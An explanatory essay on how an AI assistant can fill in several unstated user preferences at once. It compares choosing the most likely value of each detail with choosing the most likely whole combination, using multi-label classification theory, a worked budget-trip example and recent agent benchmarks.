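# How an AI assistant should fill in several unstated preferences at once

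## What a request leaves unsaid, and two rules for filling it in

An AI assistant that books travel, shops or repairs software for someone has to decide more than the person has told it. A request like "book me a trip" doesn't specify the hotel, dates or airline. The assistant can ask, but often it guesses from the request and whatever it knows about the person. Guessing one preference is an ordinary prediction problem, but guessing several is harder because the best guesses for each one separately may not combine into a good guess about the whole. Statisticians know this problem from multi-label classification, which assigns several labels to one item (all the topics of a news article, say), and much of the mathematics comes from there.

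Developers already expect their AI systems to guess unstated preferences. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's published rules for its models, describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference. OpenAI also expects agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, to fill in missing details in instructions themselves while carefully controlling the real-world effects of their actions.

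### Two extras out of three

Suppose a user asks for a city trip on a fixed budget. The money pays for the basic trip and for any two of three extras: a direct flight, a central hotel and a third night. The user wants two of them but does not mention which. From what it knows about the user, the assistant arrives at these probabilities (invented here, and deliberately close together):

- flight and hotel, 0.35
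- flight and third night, 0.33
- hotel and third night, 0.32

Each extra is a *detail*, something the request leaves open and the assistant must settle. Here every detail has two values, in or out. An *interpretation* assigns a value to every detail, such as "flight in, hotel in, third night out". The probability of an interpretation is its *joint probability*. Three details with two values each allow eight interpretations, and in this example the other five each have a joint probability of zero.

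The *marginal probability* of a value for one detail is the total probability of all the interpretations that include that value. The user wants the direct flight in two of the three interpretations, so its marginal probability is 0.35 + 0.33 = 0.68. Calculated the same way, the marginal probability is 0.67 for the central hotel and 0.65 for the third night.

An assistant can turn these numbers into a booking in two simple ways. The *per-detail rule* gives each detail the value with the highest marginal probability. Each extra is more likely wanted than not, so the rule includes all three. But the user doesn't want all three under any interpretation of the request, and that trip would exceed the budget. The *joint rule* chooses the interpretation with the highest joint probability, which statisticians call the joint mode. Here, the joint mode is flight and hotel.

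| What the user wants | Probability | Details wrong under the per-detail rule (all three extras) | Details wrong under the joint rule (flight and hotel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight and hotel | 0.35 | 1 | 0 |
| Flight and third night | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |
| Hotel and third night | 0.32 | 1 | 2 |
| Average number wrong | | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Chance that everything is right | | 0% | 35% |

The per-detail choice always gets exactly one detail wrong, the extra that the user was willing to give up. The joint choice gets everything right 35% of the time. Otherwise it gets two details wrong, because it includes an extra the user did not want and leaves out one the user did, so it averages 2 × 0.65 = 1.30 mistakes. The per-detail rule therefore makes fewer mistakes on average, but it never gets every detail right.

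Both ways of scoring have standard names. *Hamming loss* is the share of details that are wrong. It is one third for the per-detail choice and averages 1.30/3, about 0.43, for the joint choice. *Subset 0/1 loss* is zero if every detail is right and one otherwise. One minus its average is the *all-correct rate*, the share of tasks on which every detail is right. In *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification*, Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012) proved that the per-detail rule is the best possible for Hamming loss and the joint rule is the best possible for subset 0/1 loss. The proofs don't show which loss an assistant should try to minimize.

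One could object that a sensible assistant would notice the overspend and drop the least likely extra. For this trip, that means dropping the third night and keeping the flight and hotel, which is the same booking the joint rule gives. The bookings would match whatever the probabilities were, because each interpretation here amounts to a choice of which extra to give up. But the assistant can notice the problem here only because there is a budget, and in some cases nothing reveals it.

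*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) gives examples from voting, where voters fill several offices, or decide several proposals, one by one. In the smallest example, three voters each back Democrats for a different two of three offices. Democrats win every office by two votes to one, although nobody voted for an all-Democratic slate. Replacing the voters with interpretations gives the budget trip example with equal probabilities. The same effect appeared in ballots from Los Angeles county in 1990, when majorities voted yes, no and yes on three environmental bond proposals. Fewer than 6% of voters had chosen that combination, which made it the fifth most common of the eight possible, while 26% had voted yes to all three and 25% no to all three. The outcome was legal, so a check for feasibility would not have ruled it out.

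Brams and colleagues caution that many people might accept a combination that is nobody's first choice, but ballots of this kind do not record second choices. Similarly, the list of three interpretations above gives the chance that the user wants each pair of extras, but not how annoyed the user would be to get a different pair.

### Why the details cannot be judged one at a time

The two rules give different answers for the trip because learning one detail changes the probability of another. The central hotel starts with a probability of 0.67. If the user mentions wanting the direct flight, that falls to 0.35/0.68, or about 0.51. If the user turns the flight down, the hotel becomes certain. This is *conditional dependence*: learning one detail still changes the probability of another after the assistant has taken into account the request and everything it knows about the user. Details are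 conditionally independent if the joint probability of every interpretation is the product of the marginal probabilities of its values.

An assistant that wrongly assumed the preferences were independent would multiply 0.68 × 0.67 × 0.65 and give the trip with all three extras a probability of about 0.30. Flight and hotel without the third night would get about 0.16. The impossible trip would seem the most probable of the eight combinations, so the assistant would book it even under the joint rule. Choosing by joint probability therefore doesn't prevent this mistake if the probabilities come from a model that treats the details as unrelated.

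The word "conditional" matters because a pattern across many users may not hold within one user's case. Travellers who book expensive flights may also tend to book expensive hotels, but if the assistant already knows how much this traveller likes to spend, knowing the flight may not help it predict the hotel. The reverse can also happen. Dembczyński and colleagues give an example in which two labels always match in half of the cases and always differ in the other half. The labels look unrelated overall, but one determines the other once you know which half a case is in. A correlation in a company's booking records, or the lack of one, is therefore weak evidence about whether the two rules will disagree for the person who is asking.

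Dembczyński and colleagues also identify two situations in which the rules must agree. One is conditional independence. The other is when an interpretation has a probability of at least one half, since each of its values then has a marginal probability of at least one half too. The trip meets neither condition, because its extras are dependent and its most probable interpretation has a probability of only 0.35. Disagreement is therefore a problem for an assistant that is unsure of its user, and may never arise for one that knows its user well.

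Some recent systems keep track of such links, but between facts about the world rather than wishes. In *LAMB*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) built a memory for agents that stores several weighted hypotheses about things the agent has not yet seen, such as whether a missing laptop is on the bed, in the drawer or on the shelf. Within each hypothesis, the memory predicts each fact separately, but because these predictions share a hypothesis, the mixture can represent the fact that a laptop on the bed is not also in the drawer. Three such hypotheses, one for each pair of extras, with weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, would reproduce the budget trip exactly. Ding and colleagues note that the mixture does not by itself exclude impossible combinations, which depends on what each hypothesis has learned to predict.

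### Three ways to get it wrong

"The assistant guessed wrong" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

The result may have a **wrong detail**. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for assistants that operate a phone, describes an agent that buys a game controller, as requested, but not one that fits the user's console. The assistant chose only the controller. The console is a fact about the user, so the remedy is to know which console the user has.

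It may have chosen a **combination that cannot work**, like the trip with all three extras. The budget covers any one or two of the extras but not all three, so checking them one by one won't reveal the problem. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TREK*, built a travel-planning benchmark around this point. Their scoring program checks that, within a single plan, every flight and hotel exists, the traveller can physically get from one place to the next on the same day, and the total stays within the budget. They argue that when an agent meets such requirements separately, this is no evidence that it can meet them together.

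Or the assistant may have chosen a **workable combination that this user does not want**, such as a flight and hotel for someone who would have given up the flight to stay another night. This now seems to be the more common problem among the strongest agents. TREK also scores the unstated needs of 13 kinds of traveller, including families with children and disabled travellers. GPT-5.6, the best of the 15 agents that Qi and colleagues tested, met those needs on only 46.3% of the tasks that involved any, while it met every other kind of requirement at least 86.7% of the time. The needs come from a fixed table that assigns certain facilities to each kind of traveller, so the figure measures attention to familiar categories of people more than insight into an individual.

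A *coherent combination* is a set of values that are possible together and that some plausible user would want together, even if this user doesn't. Flight and hotel is a coherent combination even for a user who wants something else. All three extras is incoherent because the budget can't cover them. A trip with no extras could be booked, but in this example it is also incoherent because no plausible user would want it.

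Coherence and accuracy can conflict. If a user wanted a hotel and a third night but the assistant chose a flight and a hotel, the booking would be coherent but two details would be wrong. If the assistant chose all three extras, only one detail would be wrong, but nobody could make the booking. Counting wrong details would rate the impossible trip higher, while checking only for coherence would accept the flight and hotel even though the assistant had misread the user.

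### How much everyday requests leave open

The budget trip is an invented example, but real requests also leave several details open. Ning and colleagues use the request "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", which doesn't specify the restaurant, the time or the size of the party. The assistant can find the restaurant in past reservations, but only the user knows the time and the party size. The 130 tasks in iPrefBench have an average of 2.87 choices that depend on the user. The assistant could infer 1.98 of these from the user's history and would have to ask about the other 0.89. The designers left these gaps on purpose, so the averages don't show how much phone users usually leave unsaid.

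Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, examined the opening requests of 718 real sessions between developers and coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer stated only the problem, at most with a little extra context. A request such as "Server crashes on empty input, fix it" leaves open whether the program should reject empty input, ignore it or use a default value. Only 5% of the requests included the desired behaviour of a fix or the reason for wanting a new feature. When Kim and colleagues cut well-documented programming tasks down to requests of this sort, the share that seven models solved fell by 6.4 percentage points on average. This fairly modest drop suggests that agents can find much of the missing information in the code, whereas an assistant booking a restaurant has no comparable place to look.

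Agents generally do worse as more information is missing. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that agents could complete from full instructions and removed information from the instructions, leaving requests as vague as "Book a reasonable flight." On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 100% to 60.5% with one piece of information missing and 38.7% with two. GPT-5.2's rate fell to 44.7% and then 40.3%, so most of its drop came with the first missing piece. These results do not show that the missing pieces interact, because even two unrelated gaps give an agent two chances to go wrong.

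Even a short command can carry several requirements. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) describes a user who says "Turn on Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment and may still need calls from emergency contacts to get through. Each of the paper's 205 scenarios has at least three criteria, and the paper reports both the share of criteria an agent meets and the share of scenarios in which it meets all of them. These measures are similar to the two scores in the trip example, where the per-detail rule does better on one score and the joint rule does better on the other.

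### Four answers

Researchers and developers have four broad answers to the question of what an assistant should do with several open details.

The first is to settle them one by one with the per-detail rule, which is simple and scales well. *CLIPer* (2026), a method for adapting a language model's style to its user, explicitly assumes that preferences such as "concise" and "funny" are independent. It therefore needs one classifier for each of d preferences, rather than one for each of their 2^d possible combinations.

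The second rule, the joint rule, is to pick the interpretation that is most probable as a whole and accept that, if it is wrong, it may be badly wrong.

A third rule, the *expected-cost rule*, chooses the interpretation that does the user the least harm on average, across all the things the user might want. Somebody has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. If every wrong detail does the same harm and the harms add up, the rule makes the same choice as the per-detail rule. If any mistake ruins the result, and all failures are equally bad, it makes the same choice as the joint rule.

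The last answer is to ask before filling everything in. One question about the third night would have raised the assistant's chance of a perfect booking well above 35%, but questions have drawbacks too. Pu and colleagues list the interruption, the delay while the assistant waits for a reply, and the trust an assistant loses when it asks too many questions.

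## The case for choosing the most likely value of each detail

The main argument for the per-detail rule is that no other rule makes fewer mistakes on average. It still looks foolish on the budget trip, where it books three extras that the user cannot afford together.

### Fewest mistakes, however the details are linked

Suppose a request leaves m details open and the assistant chooses the value aᵢ for detail i. If pᵢ(aᵢ) is the marginal probability of that value, the assistant gets the detail wrong with probability 1 − pᵢ(aᵢ). The expected Hamming loss is therefore

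(1/m) × [(1 − p₁(a₁)) + (1 − p₂(a₂)) + … + (1 − pₘ(aₘ))]

Each choice affects only one term, so the assistant minimises the total by minimising each term, which means giving every detail its most probable value. This holds even when the details depend on one another, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. For the budget trip, the three terms in the brackets are 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35, which add up to the 1.00 mistakes found earlier.

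The result also holds if some details matter more than others. If a wrong hotel does three times as much harm as a wrong seat, the hotel gets three times the weight, but the most probable hotel is still the best choice as long as every wrong hotel is equally bad.

The joint rule can also lead to choices that look foolish. Suppose there are four possible extras and no budget limit. The user wants a bare trip with no extras with probability 0.20, all four extras with probability 0.16, and each of the four combinations of three extras with probability 0.16. Under the joint rule, the assistant books the bare trip, even though there is an 80% chance that the user wants at least three extras. Under the per-detail rule, it books all four, because each has a marginal probability of 0.64. Booking all four averages 1.44 mistakes, compared with 2.56 for the bare trip. The joint rule's only advantage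 is a 20% chance of getting everything right, compared with 16% for the per-detail rule.

*A generalized risk approach to path inference based on hidden Markov models* (Lember and Koloydenko, 2010) raises the same problem for models that infer a sequence of hidden states from observations, such as the genes in a stretch of DNA. The most probable sequence may be unlike most of the other plausible ones, and a group of similar sequences may together be more probable. In one example from real data with six possible states, choosing the most probable sequence and choosing the most probable state at each position differed in accuracy by more than 13%.

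### When the joint rule gives the same answer

Dembczyński and colleagues give short proofs that the rules agree if the details are conditionally independent or if one interpretation has a probability of at least one half.

If the details are independent, the joint probability of an interpretation is p₁(a₁) × p₂(a₂) × … × pₘ(aₘ). The assistant can choose each value separately, so the product is largest when every factor is largest. The most probable interpretation therefore consists of the most probable value of each detail. By the same reasoning, if groups of details are independent of one another, the rules can give different values only for details within the same group.

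The second proof starts from the fact that whenever an interpretation is right, each of its values is right too. Each value is therefore at least as probable as the whole interpretation. If the interpretation has a probability of at least one half, no other value of any detail can be more probable, though there may be a tie at exactly one half.

If the most likely combination of details has a probability above 0.5, choosing the most likely value of each detail gives the same combination. A lower threshold would not guarantee this. *Bayes Optimal Multilabel Classification via Probabilistic Classifier Chains* (Dembczyński, Cheng and Hüllermeier, 2010) gives an example with two labels. If the labels stand for two extras, the user wants neither with probability 0.4, only the first with probability 0.3, and both with probability 0.3. The joint rule chooses neither, but the per-detail rule includes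 the first extra because its marginal probability is 0.6. The rules still disagree if the three probabilities are 0.49, 0.255 and 0.255.

An assistant that has arranged a dozen similar trips for its user and is 80% sure of the complete package is well above the threshold. It can choose the most likely value of each detail separately and still get the most likely combination, however closely the details are linked.

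The assistant can often confirm that the per-detail choice is a joint mode without estimating any joint probabilities. The chance that at least one detail is wrong is never more than the sum of the chances that each one is wrong. If that sum, which is also the expected number of mistakes, is at most one half, the per-detail choice is completely right with a probability of at least one half, so it must be a joint mode. Five details at 90% each pass this test, and so do ten at 95%. The budget trip fails, with one expected mistake. If the assistant is overconfident, its choice will pass the test when it shouldn't.

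### One predictor for each detail

*Binary relevance* is the simplest way to apply the per-detail rule. It trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label and ignores the other labels. *Classifier Chains* (2019), a review of a competing method, calls it a typical baseline in multi-label research.

Choosing the most likely value of each detail is hard to improve on, partly because the assistant has far fewer probabilities to estimate. For ten yes-or-no details, it needs only ten marginal probabilities, whereas a full joint distribution has 1,023 independent numbers. A single user's history will contain very few of the possible combinations.

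Dembczyński and colleagues showed the effect in simulations with only 50 training examples. They compared binary relevance with *label powerset*, which treats every combination of labels as a separate class and predicts the most probable one. When random errors affected each label independently, label powerset broke down as the number of labels grew, because most combinations never appeared in the training data. It also did worse than binary relevance when the same random errors affected every label at once, even though there were then far fewer combinations to learn. Both methods had the same ideal answer in each experiment, so the difference came from how hard that answer was to learn.

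Binary relevance also does well on real data. Dembczyński and colleagues tested eight methods on a dataset of yeast genes with 14 labels, and binary relevance had the lowest Hamming loss, though several others were very close. *Minimal Learning Machine for Multi-Label Learning* (2023) describes an earlier comparison in which binary relevance built on random forests, which combine many decision trees, was always among the best methods.

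More surprisingly, training for Hamming loss sometimes gives a better all-correct rate than training for the all-correct rate itself. Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Multi-label classification*, trained linear classifiers both ways on six datasets:

| Dataset | Number of labels | All-correct rate, trained for Hamming loss | All-correct rate, trained for subset 0/1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 5 | 47.1% | 39.6% |
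| Emotions (music) | 6 | 28.8% | 24.0% |
| Scene (photographs) | 6 | 62.8% | 51.5% |
| Enron (text) | 53 | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| RCV1 (text) | 101 | 7.9% | 11.1% |
| BibTeX (text) | 159 | 19.0% | 19.8% |

Wu and Zhu explain the pattern with bounds on how much worse a trained classifier can do on new data. Training for Hamming loss gives a bound on subset 0/1 loss that grows in proportion to the number of labels. Training for subset 0/1 loss directly gives a bound that grows only with the square root of that number, but the training loss is harder to reduce. With few labels, the easier training matters more than the slower growth. This is consistent with the theorem that the joint rule is best for subset 0/1 loss, because the theorem assumes the true probabilities are known, while Wu and Zhu's classifiers had to learn from examples.

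Requests to an assistant often have only a few open details, so these results seem encouraging for the per-detail rule. But the rule may have been compared against a weak method. In experiments by Dembczyński and colleagues, label powerset got every label right 34.7% of the time on Emotions and 68.5% on Scene, better than either of Wu and Zhu's classifiers on the same datasets. The comparison is rough because the two teams divided the data differently. Wu and Zhu also leave open whether their direct training method finds the joint mode.

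### Learning together, choosing separately

An assistant that chooses each detail separately can still use evidence about one detail to help predict another. For example, if a traveller's choices of flight and hotel both depend on how much they like to spend, their past hotels can help predict which flight they will want.

Dembczyński and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two labels depend on the available information in exactly the same way and differ only in random noise. A developer can then pool the examples for both labels and train on twice as much data. If the labels are only similar, pooling introduces a bias, and it helps only if the larger sample reduces random error by more than the bias adds.

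*Stacking* first trains a classifier for each label, then trains a second set that adjusts each prediction based on the others. In the simulations with 50 examples, stacking had a lower Hamming loss than binary relevance when the labels followed related patterns, and the improvement was greatest when the patterns were identical. When the labels were unrelated, stacking did slightly worse.

Sharing information between labels can help even when they are unrelated. Read (2022), in *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer*, explains part of the benefit using the James–Stein estimator. When someone estimates three or more unrelated averages, pulling all the estimates towards zero by an amount calculated from all of them can reduce the total squared error. This makes the estimates less sensitive to chance features of a small sample. In Read's simulations the gains were very slight unless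 there were many labels or very few examples. An assistant usually has very few examples from a new user.

Some of the gains researchers have credited to dependence between labels have a different cause. A linear classifier cannot learn the pattern "one or the other but not both", but Read shows that it can if it also receives the output of a classifier for "both". The second classifier helps by making the first one more powerful. Dembczyński and colleagues found that binary relevance could learn patterns of this type by itself with a more flexible classifier.

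### What a wrong detail costs

Counting mistakes makes sense if the user can correct a wrong detail and keep the rest. Kristjansson, Culotta and colleagues (2004), in *Interactive Information Extraction with Constrained Conditional Random Fields*, studied such corrections in a system that filled in contact records from emails and web pages. They simulated a user who fixed each wrong field with one action. The user needed an average of 0.73 actions per record, compared with 6.31 to fill in the whole record by hand. The 0.73 is the average number of wrong fields per record, which equals Hamming loss multiplied by the number of fields. Choosing the most likely value of each detail minimizes the expected number of these corrections.

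The calculation changes if the system learns from each correction. If it has swapped the first and last names of a man called Charles Stanley, it should fix the second name once the user corrects the first. When Kristjansson and colleagues let the system revise the remaining fields after one correction, the average fell to 0.63 actions.

On the budget trip, this kind of updating reverses the ranking of the two rules. If the assistant has proposed the flight and the hotel, and the user names the one to drop, only one interpretation is left, so a single correction fixes both mistakes. The joint choice then needs 0.65 corrections on average instead of 1.30, while the proposal with all three extras still needs exactly one. The ease of correcting single details therefore favors the per-detail rule mainly when the assistant treats each correction in isolation.

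The user also has to say which detail is wrong. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, study conversations in which the user rejects a proposal without explaining why. Their method, Loci, scores each of the assistant's earlier inferences by how much of what the user probably wants it would rule out. It deletes inferences with very high scores, asks the user about doubtful ones and keeps the rest. Across four domains, Loci needed 46–79% fewer additional turns to reach the right answer than the best alternative. Keeping the correct details saves the user effort, but Loci finds the wrong ones by comparing them with complete sets of wishes, which a list of marginal probabilities doesn't provide.

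Correcting an agent can be much harder than correcting a form. In the user study *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), many participants struggled to recover from agents' errors, and several saw agents repeat the same failed steps. Some wanted to edit the agent's slides themselves instead of asking for another version. Many wanted to choose their own flights, because the number of stops, the time of day and their frequent-flyer miles affected one another in ways that were hard to put into instructions.

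Language models may also stick to their first guesses. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that 15 models scored 39% lower on average when simulated users revealed a task over several turns instead of all at once. The models tended to make assumptions early and rely on them too much. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, not a lack of ability. They reduced the drop substantially by addressing that gap.

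More recent agents can keep a correction in place, but they don't always do so. In *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for recovering from errors, between 67% and 100% of corrections lasted to the end of the task, depending on the model. Even when the testing software had corrected the error for them, agents undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs. Counting failed attempts, each complete recovery took 21 agent calls with GPT-6.1-sol and 415 with the much older Llama-3.3-70B. Agent calls measure computing work, not the user's time, and the errors were not specifically misread preferences. Still, the results suggest that it is too optimistic to expect a single correction to fix a wrong detail once an agent has started to act.

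### Combinations that cannot happen

The main objection to the per-detail rule is that it can choose a combination with zero probability. Lember and Koloydenko note that this problem is well known in models of hidden sequences, where choosing the most probable state at each step can produce an impossible sequence. *Generalized Centroid Estimators in Bioinformatics* warns of the same problem in biology, where "chimeric" predictions about how a molecule folds can arise when the probability is split between two groups of structures that exclude each other.

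Defenders of the rule can reply that the assistant should impose the hard constraints afterwards. Lember and Koloydenko define a constrained version, which considers only the sequences with a probability above zero and chooses the one with the fewest expected mistakes. They also show how to compute it efficiently. For the budget trip, an assistant can simply compare every booking:

| Booking | Expected number of wrong details | Within budget? |
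|---|---|---|
| All three extras | 1.00 | No |
| Flight and hotel | 1.30 | Yes |
| Flight and third night | 1.34 | Yes |
| Hotel and third night | 1.36 | Yes |
| Flight only | 1.64 | Yes |
| Hotel only | 1.66 | Yes |
| Third night only | 1.70 | Yes |
| No extras | 2.00 | Yes |

The best booking within the budget is again the joint mode, which adds 0.30 expected mistakes. In general, leaving out an extra with a marginal probability of p adds 2p − 1 expected mistakes, so the assistant should choose the affordable set of extras with the largest total of 2p − 1. This is the knapsack problem (fitting the most valuable items into a limited space), and solving it requires only marginal probabilities and prices.

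The reply works for the budget trip, but the constraint has to exclude any trip the user has already ruled out. Lember and Koloydenko point out that some earlier researchers excluded only sequences that the model could never produce, so they let through sequences that were possible in general but impossible given the observations. An assistant would make the same mistake if it checked only that a booking site would accept the trip.

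Constraints also don't remove combinations that are possible but very unlikely. In Lember and Koloydenko's experiments, the constrained rule still sometimes returned sequences with very low probability. The Los Angeles bond votes had the same problem, since their outcome was legal but unpopular. Another remedy, suggested by the work on folding molecules, is to pick one group of similar structures first and apply the per-detail rule within it. For the trip with four extras, the assistant would first decide between a bare trip and a well-equipped one. But choosing the group already requires some knowledge of which details go together.

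Finally, the assistant can only enforce constraints it knows about. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks with missing or ambiguous information. When the constraints were unclear, agents' task completion rate was only 2.1 percentage points lower than with full instructions, but the rate at which they respected the constraints fell by 73 points. An assistant that doesn't know the user's budget could book all three extras without noticing anything wrong.

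## The case for choosing the most probable combination

An assistant that follows the joint rule needs no separate check to avoid the trip with all three extras, because that trip has a joint probability of zero and some other interpretation always has a higher probability. If the probabilities are right, the assistant will book a trip this user might want. The per-detail rule doesn't guarantee this, even with perfect probabilities.

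### The best chance of getting everything right

The joint rule also minimises subset 0/1 loss, which treats any mistake as a complete failure. If the assistant chooses interpretation a, it avoids the loss only when the user wants exactly a. The expected loss is therefore

1 − P(a)

where P(a) is the joint probability of a. This is smallest when P(a) is largest, so the best choice is the joint mode. Unlike Hamming loss, subset 0/1 loss doesn't split into a separate term for each detail, so the assistant can't minimise it by settling one detail at a time.

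This score suits tasks in which a partly right result is useless. For example, a mail program connects to its server only if the address, port and encryption setting are all correct. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Classifier Chains*, Poggia and Read (2026) name medicine as a field where a predicted set of labels should match the true set exactly.

Developers may also end up optimising for subset 0/1 loss without having chosen it. Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013) point out in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* that several standard methods minimise a substitute for this loss. One is the conditional random field, which Kristjansson and colleagues used to fill in contact records.

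### What the wrong rule can cost

Dembczyński and colleagues worked out how badly each rule can do on the score that favours the other rule. They call the gap between a rule's expected loss and the lowest possible expected loss the rule's *regret*.

The per-detail rule's regret in subset 0/1 loss is always below 0.5. The two rules agree whenever the most probable combination has a probability of at least 0.5. When its probability is lower, the rules can disagree, but the regret cannot exceed that probability. The regret can still come very close to 0.5. Suppose there is a 49% chance that the user wants only the direct flight, a 49% chance that the user wants the hotel and the third night without the flight, and a 2% chance that the user wants no extras. Each extra has a marginal probability of 0.49, so under the per-detail rule the assistant books none of them and gets everything right 2%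 of the time. Choosing either of the two more probable combinations would get everything right 49% of the time, so the regret is 0.47.

With m details, where m is more than three, the joint rule's regret in Hamming loss can approach (m − 2)/(m + 2). That limit is a third of the details when there are four, two thirds when there are ten and 82% when there are twenty. In the worst case, no other likely interpretation is close to the joint mode, and slightly less probable ones cluster around its exact opposite. In the earlier example of a trip with four possible extras, the joint rule made 1.12 more mistakes than the per-detail rule, a regret of 0.28 against a limit of 0.33.

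These limits describe extreme cases, and their units differ because one counts whole tasks and the other counts details. On the budget trip, the regret is 0.35 for the per-detail rule and 0.10 for the joint rule. The limits do mean that no single method will always do well on both scores.

### Learning which combinations are likely

To apply the joint rule, an assistant needs to know something about how probable whole interpretations are. The most direct way to learn this is label powerset, which treats each combination as a separate class. If the training records came from travellers with this budget, the classes would be the three affordable pairs. The assistant could never return all three extras, because no record would contain them. But most versions of the method assign zero probability to any combination missing from the records, so a user who wanted an unusual but sensible one would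 never get it.

A *classifier chain* avoids listing the combinations. The developer puts the details in some order and trains one classifier for each. The classifier for the first detail sees only the request and what the assistant knows about the user. Each later classifier also sees the values of all the details before it. Their outputs multiply to give the joint probability:

P(a₁, …, aₘ) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × … × P(aₘ | a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

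Here P(a₂ | a₁) means the probability of a₂ given a₁. Ten yes-or-no details need ten classifiers, while label powerset could need 1,024 classes.

In the original method, the assistant uses the chain *greedily*. It takes the more probable value of the first detail, treats it as settled, and moves on to the next. In a 2010 paper, Dembczyński and colleagues introduced *probabilistic classifier chains*, which are trained the same way. With these, the assistant computes the product for every combination and chooses the combination with the largest product.

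On the budget trip, the result of the greedy method depends on where the assistant starts:

| Order | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Booking | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, hotel, third night | Flight in (0.68) | Hotel in (0.51) | Third night out (1.00) | Flight and hotel | 0.35 |
| Third night, flight, hotel | Third night in (0.65) | Flight in (0.51) | Hotel out (1.00) | Flight and third night | 0.33 |

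Each number in brackets is the probability of that value given the earlier choices. The four orders that start with the flight or the hotel lead to the joint mode, but the two that start with the third night do not. Every order gives an affordable trip that the user might want. Greedy chains in general give combinations that the user might want, provided that the probabilities are correct. With yes-or-no details, each step picks a value with a conditional probability of at least one half, so the product can't be zero.

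A greedy chain can therefore keep its choices coherent without finding the most probable combination. In an example from the 2010 paper, three combinations of three labels have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The two less probable combinations share a value for the first label, which gives that value a probability of 0.60. The greedy method picks that value, which rules out the combination with a probability of 0.40.

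The order of the classifiers matters because they are imperfect, and changing the order changes the information each one learns from. It would make no difference if the probabilities were exact and the assistant checked every combination. Six labels can be ordered in 720 ways, and *Classifier Chains* reports clear differences in performance among the orders tested on a six-label dataset.

Mistakes can also spread along the chain. Senge, del Coz and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification*, trace this to how the classifiers are trained. Each one receives the true values of the earlier labels in training but only predictions in use. If each prediction were independently wrong 10% of the time, the tenth classifier would receive nine correct labels only 39% of the time. Senge and colleagues trained chains in 500 random orders on each of three datasets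 and compared the errors at each position with those of binary relevance, which predicts every label separately. On two datasets the chain did worse from the first position, and the gap widened with each one after it. On the third it did better in the early positions, then fell behind.

When labels depend strongly on each other, a chain is more useful, but its early mistakes also affect later predictions more. In simulations with strongly related labels, Senge and colleagues found that the chain's advantage lasted only up to about 15 labels. They suggest predicting the easiest labels first. Poggia and Read compare a chain's runs of confident mistakes to hallucination in language models, which also build each new output on earlier ones.

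One remedy is to train several chains in different orders and take a majority vote on each label. This makes the result less dependent on any single order, but it can bring back the impossible trip. If a third of the chains returned each affordable pair, every extra would get two thirds of the votes and be included. In a simulation with five labels, Dembczyński and colleagues found that adding chains seemed to move the predictions from the joint mode towards the per-detail answer. It is safer to average the chains' joint distributions and then choose the most probable combination.

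### Tests on artificial and real data

Dembczyński and colleagues designed one simulation to make the rules give different answers. They scattered points in a circle, drew a straight line for each label, and set each point's labels by which side of each line it fell on. Then they flipped exactly one randomly chosen label at every point. When there are three labels and all start as "yes", this is equivalent to the budget trip with equal probabilities.

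Dembczyński and colleagues varied the number of labels from two to ten. With ten, an ideal answer that chooses the most probable value for each label separately gets 10% of the labels wrong and is never completely right. Picking any one of the ten equally probable combinations is completely right 10% of the time but gets 18% of the labels wrong on average. The trained classifiers showed the same conflict. Binary relevance and stacking (which adjusts each prediction in light of the others) had the lowest Hamming loss, and label powerset had the lowest subset 0/1 loss. The greedy chain found the joint mode well when there were few labels but did worse as the number grew. They blame this mainly on linear classifiers that were too simple to learn the dependence between labels, though the greedy search may have contributed.

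They also tested RAKEL, a compromise that applies label powerset to small random groups of labels and combines the results by voting. With eight labels and groups of two to six, it produced a range of trade-offs between the two losses.

On real data, the joint approach gained a lot on one score and usually lost a little on the other. The table compares binary relevance with label powerset, both built on linear classifiers:

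| Dataset | Number of labels | Labels wrong, binary relevance | Labels wrong, label powerset | All-correct rate, binary relevance | All-correct rate, label powerset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene (photographs) | 6 | 10.1% | 9.4% | 51.1% | 68.5% |
| Emotions (music) | 6 | 20.7% | 21.3% | 22.3% | 34.7% |
| Yeast (genes) | 14 | 19.8% | 21.0% | 15.9% | 24.9% |
| Medical (patient notes) | 45 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 46.2% | 55.7% |

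Part of label powerset's gain may come from its flexibility rather than the joint rule, because it combines several linear classifiers to choose among many classes. Dembczyński and colleagues repeated the test with more flexible classifiers based on rules. On Medical, this raised binary relevance's all-correct rate to 59.1%, ahead of label powerset, and a greedy chain did best with 62.3%. Medical has 45 labels and only 333 training examples, so label powerset had little data to learn from. Label powerset kept a clear lead on the other three datasets, including a gap of almost 16 percentage points on Scene.

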